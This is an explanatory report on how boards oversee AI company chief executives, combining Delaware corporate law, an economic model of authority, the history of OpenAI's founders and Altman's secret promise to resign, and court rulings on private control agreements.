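# Board oversight of AI company chief executives: key-person risk, private agreements and shadow boards

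## What a board can do about a chief executive

A board of directors has legal authority over a company or nonprofit, including the power to hire and dismiss its chief executive. Managers run the organisation from day to day, while directors mostly have other jobs and meet a few times a year. At developers of advanced AI, the board's power over the chief executive matters to more people than usual, because the executive's decisions about what to build and release can affect people who own no shares and have no vote. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but he was chief executive again within a week.

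### Directors and their votes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all Delaware corporations. Under section 141 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the board manages the corporation or directs those who do, unless the charter gives that job to someone else. *The Delaware Way*, from the State of Delaware, counts hiring and firing executives among the board's business decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a business decision that directors made with due care and in good faith, so long as most of them had no conflict of interest, even if the decision turns out badly. A board can therefore dismiss a chief executive without proving misconduct, though an employment contract may make the dismissal expensive.

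A minority of directors can be enough to dismiss a chief executive. By default, a majority of all directors makes a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, and a majority of those present decides. On a nine-member board, five directors can meet and three of them can dismiss the chief executive. A company's bylaws, its internal rules, can lower the quorum to a third of the board or require a larger majority. Directors can also act in writing without meeting, but only if all of them consent, so a chief executive who sits on the board can block this.

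Firing a chief executive does not remove them from the board. Only shareholders, not fellow directors, can remove a director, a rule that Mondaq's *Removal of directors of a Delaware corporation* traces through the 2010 case Kurtz v. Holbrook. Shareholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the votes can generally remove them with or without cause. The main exception is a staggered board, whose members' terms end in different years. Shareholders need cause to remove those members unless the charter provides otherwise. Nonprofits have no shareholders. Some have members who elect the board, and in many others the sitting directors choose their successors.

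### Whom directors serve

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organisation and its purpose. Whether they have a good reason to dismiss a chief executive depends on that purpose.

In an ordinary company, directors owe their duty to the corporation and its stockholders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that because most investors hold diversified portfolios, Meta's directors should avoid profits that come at the expense of the wider economy. The judge, Laster, dismissed the case because directors serve stockholders as investors in that one company, though a company can write a different duty into its charter. According to the law firm Cooley in *Court holds Revlon duties don’t apply to PBC in change of control transaction* (2026), the general rule is that directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider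 other people's interests only as far as doing so serves the stockholders' financial interests. So a director who thinks the chief executive is profitable but dangerous has to express the danger as a business risk, such as lawsuits or lost customers. This is usually not hard, because the business judgment rule gives directors wide discretion. Directors also may not let the company break the law for profit.

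Directors of a nonprofit owe loyalty to the organisation and its stated mission. They can dismiss a chief executive who is making the organisation richer if they judge that the mission is suffering. No investor can sue them for the lost money, and the outsider with standing to object is usually a state attorney general.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic has this form, and so does OpenAI's for-profit company. The balancing duty is hard to enforce. Under the Delaware General Corporation Law's subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares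 or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A director satisfies the duty by making a decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Delaware's Court of Chancery first applied that test in July 2026. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was short of cash and accepted a rescue that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued the directors who had approved it. According to Cooley, they lost because they challenged only the search for a better price and never alleged that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the other two interests. The same protection would presumably cover a board that dismissed a chief executive for neglecting the public benefit, or one that looked into the matter and kept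 the chief executive.

### Shares with extra votes

Ordinary shares carry one vote each, so a shareholder's voting power matches their investment. Many technology companies break that link by issuing a second class of stock. Meta's publicly traded Class A shares carry one vote each, while its Class B shares, which only insiders hold, carry ten. Laster noted that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, had majority control of the company with 13.6% of its equity. A class of stock can also carry the right to elect particular directors, and then only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Even a single special voting share can carry votes, or the right to elect directors, far out of proportion to the money invested. Founders usually defend such arrangements as protection for long-term plans. The record is mixed. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares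 put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, credits Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders with decade-long bets that paid off under this kind of control, but also points to many companies where it entrenched failure.

### Promises outside the charter

A side agreement is a promise among founders, executives or investors about control of a company that, unlike share classes, does not appear in the company's governing documents. It may be written or unwritten. One example is the reported promise among OpenAI's founders about when Altman would resign. Side agreements need not be secret or improper. As part of MPower's rescue, the lenders signed a separate governance agreement that let them name a majority of the board and veto the hiring and firing of management. MPower's directors knew about that agreement and had approved it. But a director who joins later may never hear of an unwritten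 understanding among three or four founders.

In this report, a shadow board is a group of people who hold in practice a power that formally belongs to the board, such as deciding when the chief executive must go. Management writing uses the phrase in an unrelated sense. Jordan and Khan's *How Shadow Boards Break Down Generational Barriers* uses it for a group of young employees who advise a company's leaders on strategy. "Shadow director" is a separate term in law, with its own legal tests. Delaware law recognizes informal power to some extent. Under its rules on conflicted transactions, several people who together control a company through an "agreement, arrangement, or understanding" count as a control group, even if none of them controls it alone.

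### Formal and real authority

Knowing more than the directors is often enough to take over a board's power, even without a side agreement. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In its model, a principal holds the formal authority and an agent works for the principal. The paper's first example of such a pair is a board and its management.

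The board and the chief executive face several possible projects that look identical until someone investigates. The board has probability E of learning what each project is worth, and the executive has probability e. If the board is informed, it picks the project it likes best. If only the executive is informed, the executive recommends a favourite and the board approves it, since refusing would leave the board with nothing and choosing blindly might be disastrous. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The executive therefore in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e.

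If a board informs itself one time in five (E = 0.2) and a diligent executive does so nine times in ten (e = 0.9), the board decides with probability 0.2 and the executive with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In the remaining 0.08 of cases, there is no project. The executive therefore makes most of the decisions even though the board keeps all its formal authority.

How much this costs the board depends on how far the two sides want the same things. Write B for what the board gains from its own favourite project, and α for the fraction of B that it gets, on average, from the executive's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the board's expected gain is

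EB + (1 − E)eαB.

With B = 100 and α = 0.5, that comes to 20 + 36 = 56. A board that always knew the answer would get 100.

Boards don't check more closely partly because checking takes time and effort, and partly because they trust the chief executive. In the model, a small increase in the board's checking, E, is worth (1 − αe)B per unit to the board, which is 55 at α = 0.5 but only 19 at α = 0.9. A board that trusts its chief executive therefore has roughly a third of the incentive to check, and it is sensible for it to check less. Checking can also reduce the executive's effort. The executive's reward for effort is proportional to 1 − E, so raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 halves it, and an executive who expects the board to overrule every proposal will put less work into finding good ones. Aghion and Tirole did not argue for maximum supervision. They also showed that urgency and overload push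 a principal towards approving whatever arrives, and remarked that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually end up rubber-stamping the annual report.

The result rests on strong assumptions. Each side learns everything or nothing, and whether one side learns is independent of whether the other does. The executive's favourite project is never bad for the board, so approving it is better than doing nothing. If one of the options is harmful and the executive can prove which, an uninformed board regains some power, because it can refuse to approve anything until the executive has ruled that option out. In the basic version, the executive does not respond to money. In a version where the executive does, performance pay increases the executive's real authority, partly because the board has less reason to check. The model also assumes that overruling the executive does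 the board no harm and that the executive never threatens to leave. Finally, it assumes that the board knows α. This may be the most awkward assumption here, because a board that is considering dismissing an executive is mostly trying to find out what α is.

### What a board needs before it can dismiss

The power to dismiss a chief executive is useful only if the board has information and controls its own membership, and if the company can survive the dismissal. The need for information follows directly from the model. The other two conditions come from considering what happens after the vote.

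The board has to get its information from sources other than the chief executive. Aghion and Tirole asked when an executive would volunteer facts that make the board's investigation easier. Let β be the share of the executive's best outcome that remains when the board gets its preferred outcome. The executive gains from a better-informed board only if β is greater than e. The executive in the example, with e = 0.9, would have to expect to keep more than nine tenths of the benefit after the board has chosen. That is conceivable on most business questions, but β is presumably close to zero when the question is whether the executive should keep the job. Directors also face little legal pressure to look elsewhere. The Delaware General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. Directors should review such material critically, according to the State of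 Delaware, but courts generally step in only for gross negligence, so a director can know very little without breaking the law.

Control over board membership matters because whoever holds it can reverse a dismissal. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then use his majority of the votes to replace them with people who would reappoint him. Everyone involved knows this, so the directors are unlikely ever to hold the first vote. At SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026, the board lacks even the formal authority to dismiss him. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, and the company told investors that only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. Axios reported in *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) that he holds that majority.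 SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, put his expected share of the total vote at about 82.4%.

Where directors choose their own successors, no shareholder can do any of this, so it is important to watch who fills the empty seats. Ideally these go to independent directors, who are not executives and have no financial or personal tie likely to sway their judgment. But the formal test of independence is fairly easy to meet. Under Delaware's rules on conflicted transactions, being nominated by an interested person is not by itself evidence that a director has a conflict.

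Key-person risk is the harm a company would suffer if one particular person left, and the bargaining power this gives that person. Aghion and Tirole mentioned in a footnote that an organisation's wish to keep key people may affect who gets their way, but left this out of their main model. An extension later in the paper comes close to it. In the extension, the principal suffers a loss by reversing the agent's choice, and so reverses it only when the gain is larger than the loss. The same reasoning applies to dismissing a chief executive. Suppose a dismissal would do 30 units of harm through resignations, lost investment and general disruption. The board would dismiss the chief executive if it found that a new one would be worth 50 more to the organisation, but not if the difference were only 10. If the harm were 60, it would not act in either case, however much it knew and however secure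 its own seats were.

The economists treated c as given. In a real company, a chief executive can raise it by hiring people whose loyalty is personal, by being the person investors trust, or by never training a successor. A board can lower it, but only if it starts long before the need arises. OpenAI's directors faced this cost in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to quit and, as Lessin recounts in *So Where's That New OpenAI Board?*, the company nearly collapsed overnight. The negotiation that brought Altman back also produced a new board.

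## OpenAI's founders and the promise to resign, 2017–2019

In June 2015, about six months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk a plan for governing it. Five people, including Altman and Musk, would make the big decisions, and whoever later ran the research team "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". Over the next few years, Altman, Musk and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, argued over who should control OpenAI, and Altman promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both wanted him to. By March 2019, Altman was both OpenAI's chief executive and a director.

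### Musk's bid for control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with Musk as its main donor. By 2017 its founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations were likely to buy. Sutskever estimated that the hardware for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people in any subject, would cost up to $10 billion. According to OpenAI (2024), the founders, including Musk, agreed that summer that the next step was a for-profit company. OpenAI published this account, with many of the founders' emails, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk. The founders never agreed on who would own and run the company.

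Musk wanted most of the shares. When the lawsuit came to trial in spring 2026, Altman testified that Musk had asked early on for 90% of the equity, DW reported. By September 2017 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk who carried messages between the two sides, was telling Brockman that Musk sounded fairly firm on 50% to 60%. Brockman and Sutskever proposed a split that gave Musk a bare majority and each of them 11%, according to Local News Matters. They were also willing to let him run the company for two or three years. Zilis had told Musk in August that their one fixed demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would end up with absolute control of AGI. Musk called this very annoying and suggested that they start their own company.

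Musk set out his own plan for the board in an email two weeks later. He would appoint four directors, and the ordinary shareholders would elect three, who would be Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as investors and independent directors joined, bringing the board to 12 or even 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, the least he was comfortable with. But each new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block a newcomer. With four seats, Musk could have stopped the board from growing and kept control if he had changed his mind. He thought such details would rarely matter because, in his experience, boards almost never fight a real battle that a single vote decides.

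Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted. Then, on September 20, they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but had shown during the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him. They feared he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary". Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because a company on track to build AGI would matter much more than any individual in it. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", in which one person would have sole control of the technology. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, might become such a dictator. They shared that fear, but did not want to build a company that would allow Musk to become one.

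The email also criticized Altman, and ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* highlighted the criticism when OpenAI published the email. Brockman and Sutskever praised Altman for standing his ground on control when they had been ready to ignore the question. But they wrote that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment, that they did not understand why the chief executive title was so important to him, and that his stated reasons had changed.

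Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Zilis reported to Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and wanted ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

The founders kept negotiating through the autumn. Musk, through Zilis, asked for two more board seats and a pledge that Brockman and Sutskever would not quit for some time. On November 6 Brockman wrote in his private journal that "the true answer is that we want him out". OpenAI acknowledged in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that the others had considered removing Musk from the board, but said they had decided it would be wrong. Musk pressed for a merger with his car company, Tesla, but failed to get it and left the board in February 2018.

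Musk's lawyers used Brockman's journal to argue that he and Altman had misled Musk about keeping OpenAI a nonprofit. In one entry, Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. In another, he wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. Musk testified that he could have founded an ordinary company but deliberately chose a nonprofit for the public good (Wang, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). Altman told the jury that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and have that control pass to his children when he died (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). In an earlier, vaguer account, OpenAI said that Musk surprised the other founders by talking about his children controlling AGI when they discussed succession.

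The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whose account of 2017 is true. The emails are better evidence than the testimony because their writers did not yet have billions of dollars at stake. They show that Musk wanted control at the start and that Brockman and Sutskever were afraid he would never give it up, though no one knows whether he would have.

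### The promise and three accounts of it

With Musk gone, Altman was the obvious person to lead OpenAI. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that he had struck a secret handshake deal with Brockman and Sutskever, under which he would get the title of chief executive in exchange for agreeing to resign if the other two deemed it necessary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the passage on the deal in full in *OpenAI #16*. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the investigation drew on documents by former colleagues, including Sutskever, who had questioned whether Altman could be trusted.

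All three men confirmed to the magazine that the pact existed. Altman disputed the description, saying he had taken the role only because others asked him to. Brockman called the pact informal and "purely altruistic". He said Altman had come up with it "unilaterally", telling Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both ever wanted him to. Brockman said they had objected, but Altman insisted it was important to him.

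The two accounts differ mainly on whether the promise was part of a trade. In the magazine's account, Altman made it in exchange for the title, while in Brockman's he got nothing in return. The wording also differs slightly. The magazine's version required the two men to deem a resignation necessary, so they presumably needed a reason, whereas in Brockman's version they only had to ask. This hardly matters in practice, because nobody else could review their reasons.

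"Honest Thoughts" makes it harder to believe that Altman was indifferent to the title, at least in 2017. But that email was about a company the founders never created, and Altman could have wanted the job and still waited for others to offer it. Brockman is not a neutral witness either, since Musk sued him alongside Altman, and by August 2026 he was running OpenAI's daily operations under Altman, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Even so, his generous account includes the essential fact that Altman had agreed to resign if the two of them asked.

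Altman, Brockman and Sutskever most likely agreed on the promise between September 2017 and March 6, 2019. On the first date, Brockman and Sutskever were still puzzling over why Altman wanted to be chief executive. On the second, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement that already called Altman chief executive. The draft listed eight directors, of whom only Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other five were Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Sue Yoon and Tasha McCauley. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the board learned of the pact later and was alarmed that its chief executive "had essentially appointed his own shadow board". Brockman and Sutskever had known all along, so the alarm must have come from other directors.

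### When the promise applies

Each of the two men either wants Altman to resign or does not, which makes four combinations.

| Brockman wants Altman to resign | Sutskever wants Altman to resign | Must Altman resign under the promise? | Can the board dismiss him anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No | Yes |

The promise takes effect only if both men want Altman gone, so the support of either one protects him from it.

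Some made-up numbers can illustrate how demanding this is. Suppose Altman has done something for which he should go, and each man, judging independently, has a 50% chance of concluding that he should. The chance that both do is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If Altman has done nothing wrong, and each man has a 10% chance of turning against him by mistake, the chance that both do is 1%. With these numbers, the promise protects a good chief executive very well but fails to remove a bad one three times out of four. If Altman had promised to resign when either man asked, it would have removed a bad chief executive 75% of the time and a good one 19% of the time.

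Brockman and Sutskever worked closely together and co-wrote "Honest Thoughts", so their judgments were not really independent. If they had always agreed, the chances would go back to 50% and 10%, and the second man's judgment would add nothing.

Sutskever and Brockman disagreed in November 2023, when Sutskever took part in the board's dismissal of Altman and Brockman resigned a few hours later (Fortune, 2023). This is the case in the third row of the table, where the promise does not require Altman to resign. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded a rival company (Fortune, 2024). The promise as Brockman described it has no rule for replacing Sutskever, so either it has lapsed or it now depends on the consent of a competitor.

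### What the promise did to the board's power

The promise took no formal power from the board, since the directors could dismiss Altman in all four cases. It may even have helped them. Brockman and Sutskever worked with Altman all the time, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms they were much more likely than the outside directors to be informed. A resignation requested by two senior colleagues would also probably cause less upheaval than a dismissal by people most of the staff had never met.

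Brockman and Sutskever were directors themselves, so they could have told the others anything they knew about Altman at a board meeting, with or without a promise. The promise added a way to act without telling the others. If all eight directors attended a meeting, dismissing Altman would have taken five votes. Under the promise, Brockman and Sutskever could have brought about the same result by themselves, even if the other five directors wanted him to stay. Those five could then have asked him to come back, but they would not have known why he had resigned.

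The promise could also have shifted power without anyone invoking it. A chief executive who has to keep at least one of two people content has a reason to listen to them more than to the other directors, including about their own budgets and jobs. When Brockman or Sutskever praised or criticised Altman, the other directors could not allow for this, because they would not have known that the two men had a private power to remove him if they acted together.

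The promise was a weak threat to Altman. Nobody outside the pact could invoke it, because nobody else knew about it. If Altman had refused to go, Brockman and Sutskever could have told the board or threatened to quit, but they could have done both without the promise, and a court probably would not have enforced something so informal. Brockman, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever, the chief scientist, also worked for Altman, and a chief executive normally has a large say over what senior staff work on and whether they keep their jobs. Brockman's position was somewhat stronger because he chaired the board. But either man would have risked his career by asking Altman to resign if the other did not join him, so each had a reason to wait for the other to speak first.

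Money also made the promise harder to keep. OpenAI's new structure gave employees a financial stake in the company, and a chief executive's sudden exit can frighten investors. Wang reported that Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion by the time of the trial. Brockman testified that the mission had always come first for him, but anyone in his position would have to be very sure before risking that much.

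The founders had already argued against relying on promises like this one. According to KION, Altman testified that he had not believed Musk's offer to reduce his control over time, because in Altman's experience with startups, leaders rarely give up power over a successful company. Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk much the same in 2017. They had also rejected the idea that their ability to leave gave them much power, and leaving was about the only sanction they would have had against Altman. An important difference favours Altman, though. Musk would have started with a majority of the board, whereas Altman's board could dismiss him whether or not he kept his word. Still, thezvi dismissed the promise, remarking that by now everyone knows what such an informal agreement is worth.

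The promise can be read as an extra check on Altman or as a removal power that three directors hid from the rest of the board. Brockman's account favours the first reading. The founders' great fear was a leader whom nobody could remove, and Altman volunteered to make himself easier to remove. It is hard to see a selfish motive for this unless he got the title in return, as Farrow and Marantz reported. In that case, he gained the most powerful job at OpenAI by offering something the rest of the board had never agreed to.

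Whichever account is right, the secrecy is hard to reconcile with the idea of an extra check, because a check works better when the directors know about it. The other directors could have asked Brockman and Sutskever from time to time whether they had any doubts, and a request from even one of them for Altman to resign would have been a valuable warning. The three men may have seen the promise as a gesture between friends that was not worth reporting. That would excuse most employees, but these men were directors of a nonprofit, one of them its chairman, and the other directors were responsible for deciding who should run it. Altman may well have meant the promise as a check, but by not telling the board, the three men turned it into a hidden power. That power was weak, so the other directors lost little actual control over Altman's job, but they did not know the terms on which he held it.

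### The Microsoft veto

Two other disputes date from the period when OpenAI set up its for-profit company and took its first big investment from Microsoft. The details of both became public through the same *New Yorker* investigation. Altman disputes or does not recall several of the events it describes, and some of the most serious claims are allegations by former insiders that no court or regulator has confirmed, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* pointed out.

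In 2018 OpenAI published a charter of principles it would follow. One of them, which insiders called the merge-and-assist clause, was meant to prevent a dangerous race. If another organisation came close to building AGI first and was doing so more safely, OpenAI would stop competing and put its resources behind that rival. In 2019 OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety work and now runs its competitor Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. Preserving this clause was at the top, and Altman agreed to it.

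That June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By his account, he confronted Altman, who denied the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and then got another colleague to confirm it directly to Altman. Altman told the magazine he does not remember this.

The veto mattered because it meant the board could no longer approve a merger alone. If the directors had concluded that a rival was ahead and safer, they could still have stopped competing and perhaps helped it in other ways, but a merger would have required the consent of an investor with a great deal of money at stake. In the draft announcement that named Altman as chief executive, OpenAI had presented its willingness to merge as a commitment that would hold even if investors got nothing.

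Tech Brew also reported the veto and traced the story to more than 200 pages of notes by Amodei. Amodei is a direct competitor of Altman's, and his account of the confrontation is the fuller one. Karen Hao described a related complaint in her book *Empire of AI*, for which she interviewed about 260 people. According to 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese article about the book, some of Amodei's team felt after the 2019 deal that Microsoft had received more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them. That complaint was about access, not mergers, so it doesn't confirm the veto, but it suggests that Amodei was not alone in feeling misled about the deal. Because the veto was part of a written contract, its existence is easier to check than what Altman said about it.

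### Karnofsky's vote

The other dispute is about a vote on the for-profit structure. Holden Karnofsky, Amodei's brother-in-law and then a leader of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board. In September 2017 Altman had already told Zilis that Karnofsky was irked by the idea of a for-profit and might offer more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. When the conversion came before the board, Karnofsky objected that it severely undervalued the nonprofit's share. "I can't do that in good faith," he said, according to Farrow and Marantz.

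Farrow and Marantz reported that notes from the time show Karnofsky voting against the new structure. An attorney for the board then warned that a dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the structure was legitimate, and the minutes recorded his vote as an abstention, apparently without his consent. Farrow and Marantz called this a potential falsification of business records. OpenAI replied that several employees remember Karnofsky abstaining, and gave the magazine the minutes.

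The date is also uncertain. Jurors in Musk's lawsuit saw documents showing that the board had approved a 2018 agreement forming the for-profit company, according to AIChief's *Brockman steps down* (2026), a repost of The Verge's trial coverage. OpenAI didn't announce the company until March 2019, so Karnofsky may have voted several months before the public heard of the plan.

The minutes are weak evidence for OpenAI's side, because the dispute is about whether they are accurate. The employees' memories are stronger evidence, but the vote took place years ago, and their memories conflict with notes from the time. If those notes are reliable, they are the best evidence either side has.

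Karnofsky's vote could not have changed the result by itself. By default a proposal needs the votes of a majority of the directors present, so an abstention counts against it just as much as a no. But a no vote recorded in the minutes, on the ground that the charity was getting too little, would have been much harder for an outsider to overlook than an abstention, and would have given a state attorney general an obvious reason to ask questions.

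## How courts treat private agreements about who runs a company

No court has ruled on Altman's promise to Brockman and Sutskever. But courts have judged similar agreements for about a century, usually after one party lost a job or a vote and sued. They have mostly let owners agree on how to vote their shares but refused to let directors promise how they will vote on the board. In 2024 Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, loosened the rules for contracts between a company and its stockholders.

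### The treasurer of the New York Giants

In 1919 Charles Stoneham, the majority owner of the New York Giants baseball club, sold 70 shares each to John McGraw, the team's manager, and Francis McQuade, a city magistrate. McQuade paid about $50,000. As part of the deal, the three men promised to use their best efforts to keep one another on the board and in office, with Stoneham as president, McGraw as vice-president and McQuade as treasurer. Any change to their salaries or to the club's policies would need the consent of all three.

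McQuade served as treasurer for nine years, but he kept challenging Stoneham's power over the club's money, and in May 1928 the board replaced him. Four of the seven directors voted for a new treasurer, McQuade voted for himself, and Stoneham and McGraw abstained. Their two votes would not have changed the result, but Stoneham controlled the four directors who voted against McQuade. The trial court found that Stoneham had removed McQuade for protecting the club and its minority stockholders, and awarded McQuade damages.

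In *McQuade v. Stoneham* (1934), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed the award of damages. It accepted that Stoneham had treated McQuade shabbily, but held that the promise to keep him in office was void. Stockholders may agree on whom to elect as directors, but directors must choose the officers by their own judgment, and they can't do so freely if they could owe damages for how they vote. McQuade had proposed a narrower rule, under which such a promise would bind directors for as long as the officer stayed loyal. The court rejected this rule because it did not want judges to have to examine directors' motives whenever an officer lost a job.

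The court's second reason was that the law barred city magistrates from taking other jobs, and Judge Lehman agreed only with this one. Lehman argued that a majority owner chooses the directors and so usually gets the officers he wants, which meant that the contract bound directors "only in a matter where freedom is a fiction rather than a fact". He added that the contract had given minority stockholders extra protection, and that Stoneham broke it because he found the protection irksome. Lehman had a point, because a rule meant to keep directors independent had helped a controlling owner get rid of the one officer who stood up to him.

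The same court retreated two years later, in *Clark v. Dodge* (1936). David Clark owned a quarter of two medicine companies and John Dodge owned the rest. Clark ran most of the business and was the only person who knew the secret formulas, so the companies faced an extreme key-person risk. In 1921 he agreed to teach one of the formulas to Dodge's son. In return, Dodge promised to vote, as both a stockholder and director, to keep Clark as general manager of one of the companies as long as he was "faithful, efficient and competent". Clark later sued, alleging that Dodge had broken the promise.

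A lower court dismissed the case because of *McQuade*, but the New York Court of Appeals revived it. The judges now asked whether the agreement harmed anyone. Clark and Dodge owned all the stock, so no other stockholders could be hurt, and Dodge was free to act if Clark became disloyal or incompetent. The court called any intrusion on the board's powers negligible and confined the broad statements in *McQuade* to the facts of that case. It was deciding only whether Clark's lawsuit could go ahead, so it took his version of events as true.

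### Directors who vote as a bloc

Delaware's section 141(a) puts the board in charge of a company but allows the charter to make other arrangements. A charter is public, and stockholders normally vote on changes to it. A side agreement can be made without disclosure or a stockholder vote.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956) concerned the American Independent Oil Company, whose stockholders named its 15 directors in proportion to their holdings. In 1950, six stockholders signed an agreement to stop the largest stockholder, Phillips Petroleum, from gaining control. Together the six held 54.5% of the shares, according to LexPlug's *Abercrombie v. Davies*. The agreement required their eight directors to vote as a bloc, as decided by at least seven of them. If seven could not agree, an arbitrator would decide. One of the eight directors, Ralph Davies, was also the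 company's president.

The bloc broke up in December 1954 over the board's power to dismiss officers. Two of its members voted to call a meeting about a new bylaw that would let the board remove any officer without cause, and the others accused them of violating the agreement. The proposal for a meeting passed nine to six. If all eight bloc members had opposed it, it would have failed eight to seven.

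Phillips and two other stockholders outside the agreement sued, and Chancellor Seitz struck down the terms that dealt with directors. Each director had a duty to use his own best judgment, and the agreement could oblige him to vote against that judgment. It also let seven of the 15 directors run the company, because seven could bind an eighth and eight votes were enough to carry the board. Seitz called Davies's part of the bargain "clearly illegal", because Davies had personally promised to vote as the bloc decided. The corporate stockholders had promised only to use their best efforts to make their representatives do so.

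The defendants answered, much as Lehman had, that modern directors vote as their stockholders want anyway. Seitz replied that stockholders could agree to try to persuade directors but could not commit them in advance. He upheld the stockholders' promises about voting their own shares, but the Delaware Supreme Court struck those down too in 1957. It held that they amounted to a voting trust, an arrangement that hands stockholders' votes to trustees, and did not meet the state's requirements for one.

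### A founder's vetoes

Ken Moelis, the founder and chief executive of the investment bank Moelis & Company, had a much more powerful agreement, which he and the bank signed in 2014 when the bank went public. According to Quimbee's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*, the board needed his approval for virtually any action, he controlled who sat on its committees, and he could in effect choose a majority of the directors. Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* notes that the bank described the agreement in its prospectus and later public filings.

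A pension fund that had owned Moelis shares since 2014 sued in 2023. In February 2024, Judge Laster held that several provisions of the agreement violated section 141(a), partly because Moelis had put them in a contract instead of its charter.

Lawyers had been writing such contracts for years. The ruling cast doubt on thousands of them, according to Neff, Gerber and colleagues in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*, and the legislature changed the law within months. Under section 122(18) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a corporation can now make certain promises to current or prospective stockholders despite section 141(a). It can agree not to take particular actions, or to take them only with someone else's approval. It can also promise that other people, including its directors, will or won't do something. The board decides the minimum the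 company must get in return. The main limit is that nobody can enforce a term against the company if it conflicts with the company's charter or would be illegal even in a charter.

A founder who owns shares might want a contract that stops the board from dismissing him without his consent. Under Laster's reading of the old law, that contract would probably have failed. Under the new section, its validity depends mainly on whether a charter could lawfully contain the same protection. If so, the board can agree to the contract without a vote of the other stockholders.

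The new section took effect on August 1, 2024, and also covers older agreements. But it did not apply to lawsuits already pending, as Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* explains, so Moelis's appeal went ahead under the old law. On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed Laster's decision without ruling on whether the vetoes were valid. Bloomberg Government's *Moelis Founder's Veto Rights Restored by Delaware Top Court* (2026) reports that the court held that the vetoes were "not void, but voidable" and that the fund had sued too late, nearly ten years after the signing.

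A company can later approve a voidable act, and a challenger who waits too long may lose the right to object. Neither is true of a void act. According to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), the court in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* asked whether the company had any lawful means of doing what it did, not whether it had chosen the right one. So a legally doubtful agreement on control can become safe from challenge if nobody sues for long enough. Delay should protect secret agreements less than public ones, because courts usually hold it against challengers only if they knew, or should have known, that they had something to challenge.

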